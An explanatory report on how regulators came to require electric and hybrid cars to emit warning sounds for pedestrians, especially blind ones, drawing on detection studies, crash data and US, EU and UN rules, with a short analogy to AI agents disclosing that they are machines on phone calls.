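# Mandating that machines be perceptible to the people around them: from quiet cars to AI agents

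## How people notice machines, and what a warning signal can tell them

Electric cars, and hybrids running on their electric motor, are much quieter at low speed than cars with a running engine. Pedestrians used engine noise to notice traffic, and blind pedestrians depended on it, so governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere require these cars to emit a sound when they move slowly. More recently, lawmakers have begun to require AI systems that talk or write to people to disclose that they are machines. Both kinds of rule are meant to help people who did not choose the machine they are dealing with and may not realise what it is, or that it is there.

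At a crossing without traffic lights, a blind pedestrian will often wait until the road is quiet and then cross. Garay-Vega, Pollard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Auditory Detectability of Hybrid Electric Vehicles by Pedestrians who are Blind* that this technique depends on any approaching vehicle being loud enough to hear from a safe distance. At a junction with lights, the pedestrian listens for the surge of traffic moving parallel to the crossing, using the sound to judge when to start and to walk in a straight line. If one car in that stream slows down, it may be about to turn across the pedestrian's path.

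A white cane or guide dog helps blind pedestrians with obstacles within reach. They get most other information through hearing, according to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) explains that the sound of a single car reveals its location, speed and direction of travel. A blind person who hears a car idling in a driveway will wait for it to pull out, or for a sign that the driver doesn't plan to move. Deborah Kent Stein, writing for the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, described how hybrids lack this "low, telltale purr", so nothing indicates that the car is there and ready to move. The federation therefore asked, in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety*, for a standard that would let pedestrians tell whether a vehicle is idling, holding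 its speed, accelerating or decelerating, as engine noise already did.

Sighted people use the same cues, mostly where they cannot see. Participants in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* relied on sound more in back streets, and one described a crossing just after a bend where noise was the main guide. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* (Pardo-Ferreira, Torrecilla-García and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 417 public-service workers in Málaga whose employers ran electric and hybrid vehicles. Sixty-six had been in a situation they considered risky because a vehicle was so quiet. As a group, the workers rated the danger at only 3 out of 10, so the missing sound seems to be an occasional problem for people who can see.

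### A by-product that nobody had to preserve

Engine noise was a by-product of burning fuel, and manufacturers spent decades trying to reduce it. People could hear a car coming because of it, but nobody had designed it for that purpose, so no rule required carmakers to keep it.

Garay-Vega and colleagues played recordings over headphones to 48 legally blind people who regularly crossed streets alone, and asked them to press a key when they heard a target vehicle. Two of the vehicles were Toyota hybrids in electric mode and two were comparable combustion Toyotas. With moderately noisy suburban sound in the background and vehicles approaching at about 10 km/h, listeners noticed the combustion cars an average of 5.5 seconds before they arrived, and the hybrids 3.3 seconds before. They missed the Prius in 21 per cent of trials, against 2 per cent for its combustion counterpart, the Matrix.

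On average, the listeners noticed the Prius in that background when it was 6.4 metres away. The researchers calculated that a driver at that speed needs about 7.8 metres to react and stop, so a pedestrian who had already stepped out would have had to get out of the way. The calculation assumes a slow reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which makes the result look worse. But the listeners were sitting still and expecting a car, and the researchers thought that distracted pedestrians on a real street would do less well.

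However, when the vehicles slowed from 32 to 16 km/h, as if to turn, listeners in the quieter background noticed the hybrids earlier, 2.5 seconds before arrival compared with 1.3 seconds for the combustion cars. This was probably because the hybrids' electronics emitted a high-pitched whine during braking. Nobody had designed the whine as a cue either, and a later generation of electronics could just as easily remove it.

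### Why only slow cars are hard to hear

A car makes noise with its engine, its tyres and the air it pushes aside. Engine noise dominates at low speed, and tyre and wind noise dominate at high speed. An electric car lacks only the engine noise.

Such comparisons use decibels (dB), usually written dB(A) when the measurement is weighted towards the pitches people hear best. The scale is logarithmic, so a sound 10 dB higher has ten times the power, and most listeners hear it as roughly twice as loud. NHTSA drove eleven combustion cars past a microphone with the engine running, then let them coast past with the engine off to approximate an electric car. At 10 km/h, a Toyota Yaris produced 56.1 dB(A) with the engine running and 46.2 dB(A) with it off. The coasting Yaris therefore gave off about a tenth of the sound power and would have seemed about half as loud. The averages for all eleven cars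 show that this gap closes quickly as speed rises.

| Speed | Engine on, dB(A) | Engine off, dB(A) | Difference, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 57.2 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| 20 km/h | 62.4 | 60.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 km/h | 67.7 | 66.7 | 1.0 |

The crossover speed is the speed above which tyre and wind noise make an electric or hybrid car detectable without an added sound. It depends on what the car is compared with. Japanese researchers compared each car with itself, with the engine on and off. NHTSA repeated that test, treating a difference of less than 3 dB as generally inaudible to people, and found that the crossover speed was 20 km/h or lower for nine of the eleven cars and 30 km/h or lower for all of them.

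But a car can be as loud as its combustion-engine counterpart and still be hard to hear. So NHTSA also used a computer model of human hearing to test whether a pedestrian would detect the coasting cars against ordinary suburban noise of 55 dB(A). Only one of the eleven cars reached the model's detection threshold at any pitch at 20 km/h, but at least ten did at 30 km/h. This second test is closer to what a pedestrian needs, though it relies on a model and one assumed level of background noise. NHTSA chose 30 km/h as its cutoff, while European regulators chose 20 km/h.

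### Pitch, and how one sound hides another

Total loudness is a poor guide to how soon people will hear a car. The slowing hybrids were slightly quieter overall than the combustion cars, but people heard them sooner because their braking whine stood out at one pitch.

Engineers describe the frequencies in a sound using one-third octave bands. They divide the audible range into ten octaves, each spanning a doubling of frequency, and split each octave into three bands. Each band is named after its centre frequency in hertz (Hz); the whine fell in the 5000 Hz band. A standard can then specify how loud a sound must be in particular bands as well as overall.

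Bands matter because one sound can mask, or hide, another at similar frequencies. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2013) explains that if a warning sound is strong in only one or two bands, background noise in those bands can cover it completely, while a sound spread over many bands will probably remain partly audible. Spreading the sound out also helps people with age-related hearing loss. Nissan put the onset of that loss at about 2000 Hz, and gave its electric Leaf's sound one peak near 2500 Hz for people with normal hearing and another near 600 Hz for those without. If so, the 5000 Hz whine would help older pedestrians least.

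Hsieh, Chen and colleagues tested masking directly in *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians’ Auditory Detectability* (2021). They seated 30 students with their backs to a loudspeaker and played synthetic warning sounds at 46 and 51 dB(A), the minimum levels in China's national standard, over recorded Shanghai traffic. As the traffic noise rose from 50 to 70 dB(A), detection of a medium-pitched warning fell from 14 per cent of trials to 3 per cent, while detection of a high-pitched one did not change significantly. Rates were below 20 per cent in every condition, too low to say with much confidence which pitch is best, and a real car would have added tyre noise. Still, young people with good hearing mostly failed to notice warning sounds at the legal minimum.

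Common street noise is strong between 630 and 1600 Hz. A warning sound in that range has to be loud to be heard, so it adds more to the overall noise level than an equally detectable sound outside the range.

### Four things a signal may convey

Engine noise delivers several kinds of information at once, which makes it easy to assume that any replacement will do so too. It helps to separate four of them:

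- **Presence:** something is there, and roughly where.
- **Nature:** what kind of thing it is.
- **Current action:** what it is doing or is about to do.
- **Responsibility:** who answers for it.

The US statute on quiet cars defines an alert sound as one that conveys a vehicle's presence, direction, location and operation, and separately requires that people be able to recognise the sound as a motor vehicle's. This covers everything on the list except responsibility. To identify who is responsible, the public relies on the number plate, which a blind pedestrian cannot read.

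A signal can convey one of these without the others. If a car sounded like birdsong, pedestrians might hear it from a good distance and know that something was there, but not that it was a car or that it was speeding up. Japan's voluntary guidelines for carmakers addressed this problem by advising against sirens, chimes, melodies, animal noises and the sounds of wind and waves.

Suppose an AI agent telephones a dental practice to move a patient's appointment. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as making calls or sending messages, with limited supervision. The person or organisation it acts for, here the patient, is its principal. The ringing phone and the voice are enough to establish the caller's presence, but if the voice passes for human, the receptionist learns nothing about the caller's nature. If the agent opened by saying that it was an automated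 system, that would be a disclosure, a perceptible signal that lets people know they are dealing with an AI system. The receptionist still wouldn't know whose system it was or whether it had authority to accept a new time. If the agent gave only the patient's name, the receptionist would know whom to hold to the appointment but might well assume that a relative was calling.

A pedestrian mainly needs to know that a vehicle is there, since the right response to almost any vehicle is to stay on the kerb. But the receptionist already knows that someone is calling and lacks the other three pieces of information.

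### Who benefits and who pays

The pedestrian and the receptionist are both affected third parties, meaning people affected by the actions of a machine they did not buy, choose or instruct. The pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker and no say in what the driver buys.

Economists would call engine noise a positive externality, a benefit to people outside the transaction. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013), in which economists at George Mason University graded the proposed US rule, interpreted NHTSA's case as an argument that the market supplies too little of this benefit because buyers do not pay for a benefit that goes to someone else. Toyota, for example, first offered Prius owners in Japan a humming device in 2010. The Independent's *Prius gets sound option to protect pedestrians* reported that the device was optional and cost 12,600 yen (£96) plus installation,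 so owners would be paying for a sound that benefited strangers. Many buyers also consider a quiet car an advantage.

NHTSA assumed that makers of fully electric cars would add sounds without a rule, and that makers of hybrids would not. Most electric-car makers were fitting or developing sounds by 2013. But Congress had passed its statute two years earlier, and NHTSA thought the remaining firms were probably waiting to see what the agency would propose. What firms did while they expected a rule is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

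The Mercatus economists' harder objection was that NHTSA had not explained why liability law or insurance premiums would fail to solve the problem. There are plausible answers. An injured pedestrian would have to show that silence caused the collision, and the claim would normally fall on the driver, who did not decide how the car sounds. Insurers would struggle to price the risk to blind people, since the crash records NHTSA used did not show whether a victim could see. And no court compensates a blind person who stops going out alone because the streets have become harder to navigate, a loss that NHTSA counted as a safety problem in its own right. These answers explain why the incentives from liability and insurance are weak, but they do not show that there are none.

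The same reasoning applies to the telephone call, except that an agent's principal may benefit when a receptionist doesn't know the caller is a machine, whereas a car owner gains little when a pedestrian doesn't notice the car. If people are more likely to hang up on a machine, disclosure puts the principal at a disadvantage even when it is free to provide.

Affected third parties also want different things. People who live beside a road hear its traffic even when they aren't crossing. *The Traffic Noise Externality*, an economic study of US noise barriers, found that house prices within 100 metres of a new barrier rose by 6.8 per cent, and estimated the national cost of traffic noise at $110 billion. These residents benefit from quiet electric cars, and adding sound to warn pedestrians reduces that benefit.

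## 2003 to 2011: quiet cars become a recognised hazard

Blind people made the first organised complaint about quiet cars, before anyone had crash figures to support it. At the National Federation of the Blind's 2003 convention, members unanimously passed Resolution 03-05, which warned that quiet vehicles might "significantly and increasingly" impair safe travel for blind people and for pedestrians in general. Hybrids had been on sale in the United States for about three years by then.

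Deborah Kent Stein, who went on to lead the campaign, discovered the problem separately that November. Her *Belling the Cat* (2011), a participant's history written to mark the campaign's success, describes how a family friend arrived in a new Toyota Prius and told her it was silent when running on its battery. Stein doubted this and stood at the kerb to listen. She heard sparrows, a distant leaf-blower and, after a minute or two, the car door opening. She asked when the drive would begin, and learned that the car had already gone to the end of the block, reversed past her and come back.

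Marc Maurer, the federation's president, then had a staff member drive a Prius past board members. Several had expected to hear the tyres and the rush of air, but those who went outside heard neither at low speed. Early in 2004 Maurer appointed Stein to chair a committee on automobile and pedestrian safety.

The committee's members found the subject uncomfortable because the federation had long argued that blind people should learn to get about in the world as it is, rather than ask society to change it for them. But that argument depended on trained people still being able to get the information they needed from their surroundings. The committee could not think of a technique for detecting a silent car, so it decided to ask for cars to be made audible again.

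For the next two years the federation had little to offer except demonstrations. At its 2005 convention, about 25 blind people stood in a hotel car park, waiting to raise a hand when a Prius went by. The car was already circling them while they were still asking when it would start. In November 2006 the federation held a conference for 40 people from 15 organisations and academic institutions. It invited all the major carmakers, but none came. About 30 participants went outside to listen for two hybrids. They generally heard a Honda Civic at about 30 feet (9 metres), but they didn't hear a Prius at all at a junction and heard it only at about 15 feet near an alley.

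Everyone at the conference agreed that something had to be done, but not on what. Then an acoustical engineer pointed out that the law already set a maximum sound level for cars, and asked why it should not also set a minimum. Any car quieter than the minimum would have to add sound. This gave the federation something specific to ask for. Regulators would also not have to decide which kinds of engine were dangerous, since the same test could apply to any car.

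### Objections and replies

When Stein asked the head of a consumer-safety group for help, he was asked how many people quiet cars had killed so far and told that without casualties he would get nowhere. The National Federation of the Blind told Congress in 2009 that federal regulators had taken the same position. The campaigners answered that they did not want to wait for a body count. Nobody could have produced one, because most states' crash records did not show whether a car was a hybrid, and those that NHTSA used did not identify blind victims.

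Toyota's spokesman, Bill Kwong, told the Wall Street Journal in 2007 that drivers and pedestrians were responsible for watching out for each other. The founder of a Prius owners' club added that white canes make blind people easy to spot, and that hybrid drivers are unusually aware of their surroundings. Stein noted that Kwong had not explained how blind pedestrians could watch out for cars. Many people with poor sight carry no cane, and a driver reversing out of a parking space may not see a cane.

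Noise campaigners argued more convincingly that adding sound would undo some of carmakers' progress in making traffic quieter. *Vehicle Motion Alarms* (Holzman, 2011) reported the view of Les Blomberg, director of the Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, that the cars were hard to hear because the streets were too loud, not because the cars were too quiet. Blomberg argued that streets would be far quieter once lorries were electric too. That may be right for a street where almost every vehicle is electric, but a quiet car is hardest to hear when most of the vehicles around it have engines, as they did everywhere in 2010.

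The federation said it wanted an inoffensive sound, unlike the beep of a reversing lorry. US workplace rules require vehicles with an obstructed rear view to have an audible reversing alarm or a person acting as lookout. The usual alarm emits a single tone at about 1000 Hz and 97 to 112 dB. People can hear it several blocks away but struggle to tell where it is coming from, because they locate sounds best below 800 Hz and above 1600 Hz. According to Holzman, alarms that adjust to the background noise, or emit a hiss that is easier to locate, had been practical for up to two decades, but most owners kept the old tone because it was cheap and because anyone who changed it might be blamed for an accident. Holzman worried that a badly chosen sound for cars could last as long.

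In *Quiet Cars and the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act*, the mobility specialist Sauerburger raised the noise objection on behalf of blind people themselves. If every hybrid idling at a junction or creeping around a car park made a sound, the background level might rise for several blocks and hide approaching vehicles from pedestrians who wait for quiet before crossing. A rule that made blind people safer in car parks could then put them at greater risk when crossing roads. Sauerburger did not estimate how much the background level would rise. That would depend on how loud the sounds were and whether stationary cars had to make them, neither of which was settled.

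Several people at the 2006 conference suggested that blind pedestrians carry a device that beeped or vibrated when a quiet car approached, and noise campaigners later took up the idea. Most of the blind participants disliked it. They asked who would pay for the device, and whether sighted pedestrians and cyclists would need one too. A vibration would convey much less than engine noise, which lets a listener follow several cars at once and hear which are slowing down. Jay Joseph, who chaired the car industry's engineering committee on quiet cars, thought such devices worth studying but accepted that blind people should not have to depend on a battery for their safety. A detector would also have moved the burden from the carmaker, whose product had removed the sound, to the pedestrian.

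### How late listeners heard a Prius

At the federation's request, Lawrence Rosenblum, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, tested how audible hybrids were. For *Are Hybrid Cars Too Quiet?*, Rosenblum and Robart (2009) recorded a Prius and a combustion Honda Accord as each drove 110 feet in a straight line across a quiet, empty car park at 5 mph (8 km/h), slowly enough to keep the Prius on its battery. The recordings were binaural, meaning they reproduced the slightly different sound reaching each ear. Blindfolded listeners then indicated which direction the car was coming from.

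Rosenblum presented the results to an NHTSA meeting in June 2008. Listeners located the Accord when it was 36 feet away and the Prius when it was 11 feet away. At 5 mph, or about 7.3 feet per second, that gave them 4.9 seconds' warning of the Accord and 1.5 seconds' of the Prius. Scientific American's *Silent but deadly?* described this finding as the most persuasive argument for noisier electric and hybrid cars.

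Background noise made the Prius even harder to hear. *Assessing the perceived safety risk from quiet electric and hybrid vehicles* (Morgan, Morris and colleagues, 2011), a study by the UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), reports that listeners in the noisier condition did not identify the car until it was 1.6 feet past them, 0.2 seconds after it would have hit them.

Whether 1.5 seconds is enough depends partly on how quickly the driver reacts. Garay-Vega and colleagues assumed a slow reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which means a driver going 5 mph needs about 20 feet to stop. That is nearly twice the distance at which listeners located the Prius. A driver who reacted within one second would need about 10 feet and barely stop in time.

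The experiment compared one hybrid with one combustion car. Its listeners knew that a car was coming, but they had to judge its direction, which is harder than detecting it. In the headphone tests by Garay-Vega and colleagues, which NHTSA first published in 2010, listeners only had to detect the car, and the gap in warning time was smaller, at about two seconds. Both experiments indicate that people hear a slow hybrid later than a comparable car with its engine running, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

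### The first count of crashes

NHTSA published its first crash study the following year. *Incidence of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles* (Hanna, 2009) used police reports of crashes between 2000 and 2007 from the 12 states that recorded vehicle identification numbers, which show whether a car is a hybrid. To keep tyre and wind noise similar, Hanna compared Toyota and Honda hybrids with combustion Toyotas and Hondas of about the same size and shape.

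Of 8,387 hybrids in crashes of any kind, 77 (0.92 per cent) had hit a pedestrian, compared with 3,578 of 559,703 combustion cars (0.64 per cent). The ratio of these percentages is 1.44. Hanna reported an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of percentages, but the two measures are almost the same for events this rare.

| What the car was doing | Hybrids that hit a pedestrian | Combustion cars that hit a pedestrian | Odds ratio |
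|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 77 of 8,387 | 3,578 of 559,703 | 1.4 |
| Going straight | 33 of 3,667 | 2,069 of 261,522 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Turning | 19 of 1,061 | 698 of 70,245 | 1.8 |
| Slowing, reversing, parking or starting | 17 of 1,454 | 514 of 90,003 | 2.1 |

The claim that hybrids were twice as likely to hit pedestrians comes from the last row. The row covers 17 hybrid crashes, compared with about eight expected at the combustion cars' rate. Hanna warned readers to treat the rates with caution because the sample was small.

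The larger difficulty is that the percentages measure the share of each group's crashes that involved a pedestrian, not the risk per car or per mile. Hanna did not know how many hybrids were on the road in those states or how far people drove them, so the study could not calculate that risk. A group's share can be higher because its cars hit more pedestrians or because they have fewer crashes of other kinds. For example, if hybrids and combustion cars cover the same total distance and each group hits 60 pedestrians a year, they pose the same risk to pedestrians. But if the hybrids have 6,000 crashes in total and the combustion cars have 10,000, the shares are 1.0 and 0.6 per cent, and the hybrids look two-thirds more dangerous.

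Hybrid owners might also have done more of their driving in towns, where there are more people to hit. The breakdown by manoeuvre is some evidence against this explanation. Town driving should also raise the pedestrian share for cars going straight, yet the clear differences appeared when cars were turning or moving slowly, when a missing engine sound should matter most. But Hanna had no record of the cars' actual speeds or of whether a hybrid's engine was running when it hit someone.

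Early versions of the Honda Insight were hybrids whose engines ran even at low speed. They might have helped separate the effect of silence from other differences between hybrids and conventional cars, or between their owners. If they too had shown a high share of pedestrian crashes, silence could not have been the cause. Hanna excluded them because they were not quiet, but there may have been too few to settle the question anyway.

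### Japan's guidelines and a bargain in Washington

Japan acted before the United States did. A government committee began considering quiet cars in July 2009, and in January 2010 the transport ministry issued guidelines for a sound at speeds below 20 km/h. The guidelines were voluntary, and manufacturers that followed them could give drivers a switch to pause the sound.

In the United States, the campaign had made little progress with carmakers until April 2007, when the Society of Automotive Engineers invited Stein and a colleague to a meeting near Detroit. The engineers told them to ask for "usable audible feedback" instead of noise, which the profession had long tried to eliminate. The society set up a committee, which some NHTSA staff joined. Some engineers admitted that hybrids had nearly hit people while moving between bays during development and testing.

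Federation members were also lobbying state legislatures. Maryland, Virginia, New York and Hawaii were among the states that considered bills on quiet cars. None adopted a sound requirement, but the bills worried manufacturers, which did not want to build cars to different sound standards in different states. They began to see the appeal of a single national rule.

Representatives Edolphus Towns and Cliff Stearns introduced the first federal bill on quiet cars in April 2008. Towns had once taught blind people to travel independently. Stearns had hesitated to support the bill until a hybrid nearly hit him and his wife in a supermarket car park. The bill gained 88 cosponsors but never came to a vote, and they reintroduced it in January 2009.

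In May 2010 two organisations of blind people and two carmakers' associations agreed on a revised text. The National Federation of the Blind announced the deal in a press release, *Key Stakeholders Agree on Measures to Protect Blind Pedestrians from Silent Cars* (2010), which said NHTSA had found hybrid and electric cars nearly twice as likely as combustion cars to be in accidents with pedestrians. Hanna had found a doubling only for a group of slow manoeuvres, and had not studied electric cars.

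Supporters attached the agreed text to a larger vehicle-safety bill, which Congress had taken up after allegations that Toyotas were accelerating out of control. The larger bill stalled, partly because carmakers opposed other sections. With only weeks of the session left, supporters went back to their separate bill. The Senate passed it unanimously on 9 December 2010, and the House passed it a week later by 379 votes to 30. President Obama signed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act on 4 January 2011.

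### What Congress required

The Act instructed the Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, to write a standard for an alert sound that would allow blind and other pedestrians to "reasonably detect" a nearby electric or hybrid vehicle below its crossover speed. Congress set no decibel figure, leaving the regulator to decide what counted as reasonable detection and how loud a car must be to achieve it.

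The alert sound must convey a vehicle's presence, direction, location and operation, and it must let pedestrians detect the vehicle in critical situations, including constant speed, acceleration and deceleration. In 2009 the federation had asked Congress to require a sound in every phase of operation, including at a full stop, with frequencies similar to those of a modern engine. The final text does not mention stationary cars. It requires the sound to be recognisable as a motor vehicle's, which leaves room for sounds that do not imitate an engine.

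The standard may not depend on the driver or the pedestrian to activate the sound. This ruled out General Motors' approach with the Chevrolet Volt, in which the driver sounded a soft horn to warn people nearby. It also prevented the regulator from relying on a device that blind people would have to carry and switch on.

Every vehicle of the same make and model must have the same sound or set of sounds, within manufacturing tolerances, so pedestrians don't have to cope with sounds that owners have chosen. Different models can still sound different. This suited manufacturers, who, as Morgan and colleagues noted, wanted sounds that would distinguish their cars from competitors'.

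Under the American rule, manufacturers may not give owners any way to disable, alter or replace the sound. Only the manufacturer or a dealer may change it, and only to correct a defect or a failure to meet the standard. Japan's guidelines were more relaxed on this point. The stricter approach makes sense because a driver who finds the sound irritating has little reason to leave it on.

Noise campaigners secured a requirement that the department consider the effect on overall community noise and consult the Environmental Protection Agency. The department also had to consult blind people's organisations, carmakers and technical standards bodies. It had 18 months to begin writing the standard and 36 months to finish, after which manufacturers would have about three years to comply fully. Cars already on the road were exempt.

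The department also had to report within four years on whether combustion cars needed a minimum sound. The engineer at the 2006 conference had proposed a minimum for every vehicle, and some combustion cars were becoming very quiet. No clause required research into the problems quiet cars were actually causing blind people, and Sauerburger complained that Congress had chosen a solution without first asking what the problem was.

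### The evidence before and after the vote

When Congress voted, it had good evidence that people hear slow hybrids later than slow combustion cars. Two research groups had shown this with different vehicles and different tasks, and the physical explanation was straightforward. The evidence that this delay was causing injuries was much weaker, consisting of individual accounts and Hanna's study. NHTSA's *Updated Analysis of Pedestrian and Pedalcyclist Crashes With Hybrid Vehicles* (2017) later noted that the study's ratios came from only 77 pedestrian crashes. Nobody had shown that an added sound would prevent collisions.

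The case for acting was still reasonable. Hybrids made up only 0.6 per cent of US passenger vehicles in 2009, so convincing crash figures would have taken years to accumulate. The Act did not apply to existing cars, so every quiet car sold in the meantime would stay quiet. And blind people who gave up walking alone would never appear in a crash database. These points supported a standard better than they supported the claim that hybrids were already hitting many more pedestrians.

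Two further crash studies appeared in 2011. In one, *Incidence Rates of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles*, Wu, Austin and Chen updated Hanna's work for NHTSA with data from 16 states and nearly three times as many hybrids. Of 24,297 hybrids in crashes, 186 had hit a pedestrian, compared with 5,699 of 1,001,000 combustion cars. The odds ratio was 1.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.56), so chance was an unlikely explanation. The ratio was 1.66 for low-speed manoeuvres, which now included turning, and 0.96, or practically no difference, for cars going straight.

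The update confirmed the pattern with stronger statistical evidence, but it used the same kind of percentage and had the same weakness. If hybrids had hit pedestrians in the same proportion of their crashes as combustion cars did, there would have been about 138 cases instead of 186, a difference of 48 among these models in up to nine years of records from each of the 16 states.

Comparisons between individual models fit the noise explanation less well. Wu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.70 for the hybrid Civic against the combustion Civic. For the Prius against the Toyota Corolla it was 1.16, which was not statistically significant, although it rose to a significant 1.54 in low-speed manoeuvres. If quietness were the whole explanation, the Prius should have had the larger excess, because listeners at the 2006 conference had missed it completely, while most of them heard the hybrid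 Civic. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order may be due to chance, but differences between the people who bought these cars could also have contributed.

Unlike the American researchers, Morgan and colleagues had the number of registered vehicles. They examined injury accidents in Great Britain from 2005 to 2008 and found that electric and hybrid cars, counted together with small vans derived from cars, hit pedestrians at the same rate as combustion ones, 5.7 a year for every 10,000 registered.

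But their figures also show that the electric and hybrid group had 30 per cent fewer accidents overall per registered vehicle. Collisions with pedestrians made up 12.3 per cent of accidents for electric and hybrid cars (61 of 495) and 8.6 per cent for combustion cars (63,575 of 737,655). The ratio is 1.43, almost exactly what Hanna found in the United States. The British and American results look contradictory mainly because they use different denominators.

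The British figures have at least two possible explanations. Electric and hybrid cars may have been no more dangerous to pedestrians than other cars, and had fewer accidents of other kinds. Or their owners may have driven fewer miles or taken more care, which should have reduced collisions with pedestrians too, but the cars' quietness may have cancelled that benefit. Morgan and colleagues suggested that these cars might cover fewer miles but spend more of them in towns, though they had no mileage data to check this. With only 61 collisions in the electric and hybrid group, chance alone could also have moved its rate by about a quarter in either direction.

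In TRL's track measurements at 7 to 8 km/h, four electric and hybrid vehicles were on average only 1 dB(A) quieter than three combustion cars, whereas NHTSA had measured a gap of about 8 dB at 10 km/h. The quietest vehicle TRL tested was a combustion car, at 51 dB(A). Background noise at the British test site explains part of the discrepancy. It was typically just 3 dB below the measured levels, so it supplied about half the recorded sound power and made the vehicles seem more alike than they were. Even so, the result supported the argument for a minimum sound level that applied to every car.

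TRL also played recordings of the vehicles to ten people with impaired vision and counted how often they failed to hear one, or heard it only when it was closer than a typical stopping distance. With semi-rural background sound, this happened in 17.3 per cent of trials with electric and hybrid vehicles and 12.3 per cent with combustion vehicles. With urban sound, the figures were 28.9 and 22.3 per cent. The difference was much larger at the lowest steady speed, where electric and hybrid vehicles were four times as likely to go unheard or be heard too late in the semi-rural setting. Morgan and colleagues concluded that there might be a risk to people with impaired vision, but its scale was "currently very small" because so few of these vehicles were on British roads.

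The British accident records could not show whether that conclusion held for blind people. Police could record a pedestrian's disability or illness as a contributing factor, and did so in two of the 62 collisions involving electric or hybrid cars and vans. But that category included poor eyesight, blackouts and influenza, so those two pedestrians may not have been blind.

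## 2014 to 2026: the European and UN standard and its spread

The European Union passed its law on quiet cars in April 2014, more than two years before NHTSA finished the American standard. *Regulation (EU) No 540/2014* (2014) required manufacturers to fit an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS), the equipment that produces the sound, in new types of hybrid and electric vehicle by 1 July 2019 and in all new ones by 1 July 2021. Most of the regulation is about reducing traffic noise, and it limits how loud other vehicles may be.

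The European Union's original annex required a continuous sound from start-up to about 20 km/h and in reverse, but set no minimum level in decibels. The sound had to indicate what the vehicle was doing and could be no louder than that of a combustion car in the same conditions. Measurable limits came from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) whose technical rules many countries outside Europe also apply. The forum adopted the limits in UN Regulation 138 in March 2016, and the European Commission added them to the EU annex in June 2017.

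### What a vehicle must emit

Regulation 138 covers cars, vans, buses and lorries that have an electric motor and can move forwards or backwards without an engine running. It does not cover motorcycles. The requirements apply from just above standstill up to 20 km/h. Testers measure the vehicle from 2 metres away at a steady 10 km/h and 20 km/h, and then in reverse. UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017) sets these minimum levels, in dB(A):

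| | 10 km/h | 20 km/h | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 50 | 56 | 47 |
| 160 Hz band | 45 | 50 | – |
| 200 Hz | 44 | 49 | – |
| 250 Hz | 43 | 48 | – |
| 315 Hz | 44 | 49 | – |
| 400 and 500 Hz | 45 | 50 | – |
| 630 to 1250 Hz | 46 | 51 | – |
| 1600 Hz | 44 | 49 | – |
| 2000 Hz | 42 | 47 | – |
| 2500 Hz | 39 | 44 | – |
| 3150 Hz | 36 | 41 | – |
| 4000 Hz | 34 | 39 | – |
| 5000 Hz | 31 | 36 | – |

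A vehicle moving forwards must reach the overall level and the minimum in at least two of the one-third octave bands. At least one of those must be the 1600 Hz band or lower, which helps people with high-frequency hearing loss. The band minimums are highest between 630 and 1250 Hz, where street noise is also strong.

A car that only just meets the minimums in two bands does not reach the required overall level. Two equally strong sounds add up to about 3 dB more than either alone, so a car that emitted exactly 46 dB in each of two bands at 10 km/h would total about 49 dB(A). The rest has to come from tyre noise or sound in other bands.

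The sound's pitch must also change with speed. Between 5 and 20 km/h, at least one tone must rise by an average of 0.8 per cent for each extra km/h, and fall again as the car slows. Over the whole range that comes to 12 per cent, or about two semitones, so a tone of 500 Hz at 5 km/h would reach 560 Hz at 20 km/h.

A vehicle without an alerting system can pass if it exceeds the overall minimums by 3 dB, reaching 53 dB(A) at 10 km/h and 59 dB(A) at 20 km/h. It is then exempt from the band and pitch requirements. Pedestrians may hear its tyres well enough, but it makes no sound designed to indicate that it is speeding up.

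A vehicle with an alerting system may emit at most 75 dB(A) when driving forwards. At 10 km/h, one car could therefore emit 50 dB(A) and another 75 dB(A), which most listeners would hear as more than five times as loud. EU law narrows this gap because it still requires the sound to be no louder than that of a comparable combustion car. Manufacturers may let drivers choose between several sounds, as long as each passes the tests.

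The regulation treats sound as a first step, and a footnote calls for later work on alternatives such as systems that detect pedestrians. Such systems could stop a car from hitting a blind person, but they would not help that person work out where the traffic is.

### The pause switch

Japan's voluntary guidelines of 2010 let manufacturers give drivers a switch to pause the sound, whereas the US Act of 2011 prohibited one. The EU's original annex required a switch within easy reach of the driver, but the sound had to come back on whenever the car restarted.

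The first version of Regulation 138 allowed manufacturers to fit a switch that turned off the warning sound. A car with a switch had to show the driver clearly when the sound was off and turn it back on at the next start. The owner's manual had to tell drivers to use the switch only when there was obviously no need for a warning and they were certain that no pedestrians were close by. This relied on drivers to notice everyone nearby, even though pedestrians they hadn't seen were among those who most needed the warning.

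Japan tried to remove the pause switch before the regulation was adopted. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to Regulation No. 138* (2016), Japan's expert told the UN working party on noise in February 2016 that the alerting system was critically important for cyclists and pedestrians, especially those with impaired vision. The World Blind Union's representative agreed, objecting that a switch would let drivers disable a safety device. The working party asked Japan to improve the wording of its proposal, and in March the World Forum adopted the regulation with the switch still in it. The World Blind Union (2016) told the forum that the minimum sound was too low, that vehicles should keep making sound while stationary, and that the pause switch should be removed.

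It won the third point within a year. That August, Japan and OICA, the carmakers' international association, submitted their *Proposal for Supplement 1 to the 00 series* (2016), which would no longer let drivers turn the system off. Manufacturers could still activate or deactivate it to suit the law in each market. Carmakers may have supported the ban because they could still install the same equipment everywhere. Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States backed the proposal in September, and the World Forum adopted it in March 2017.

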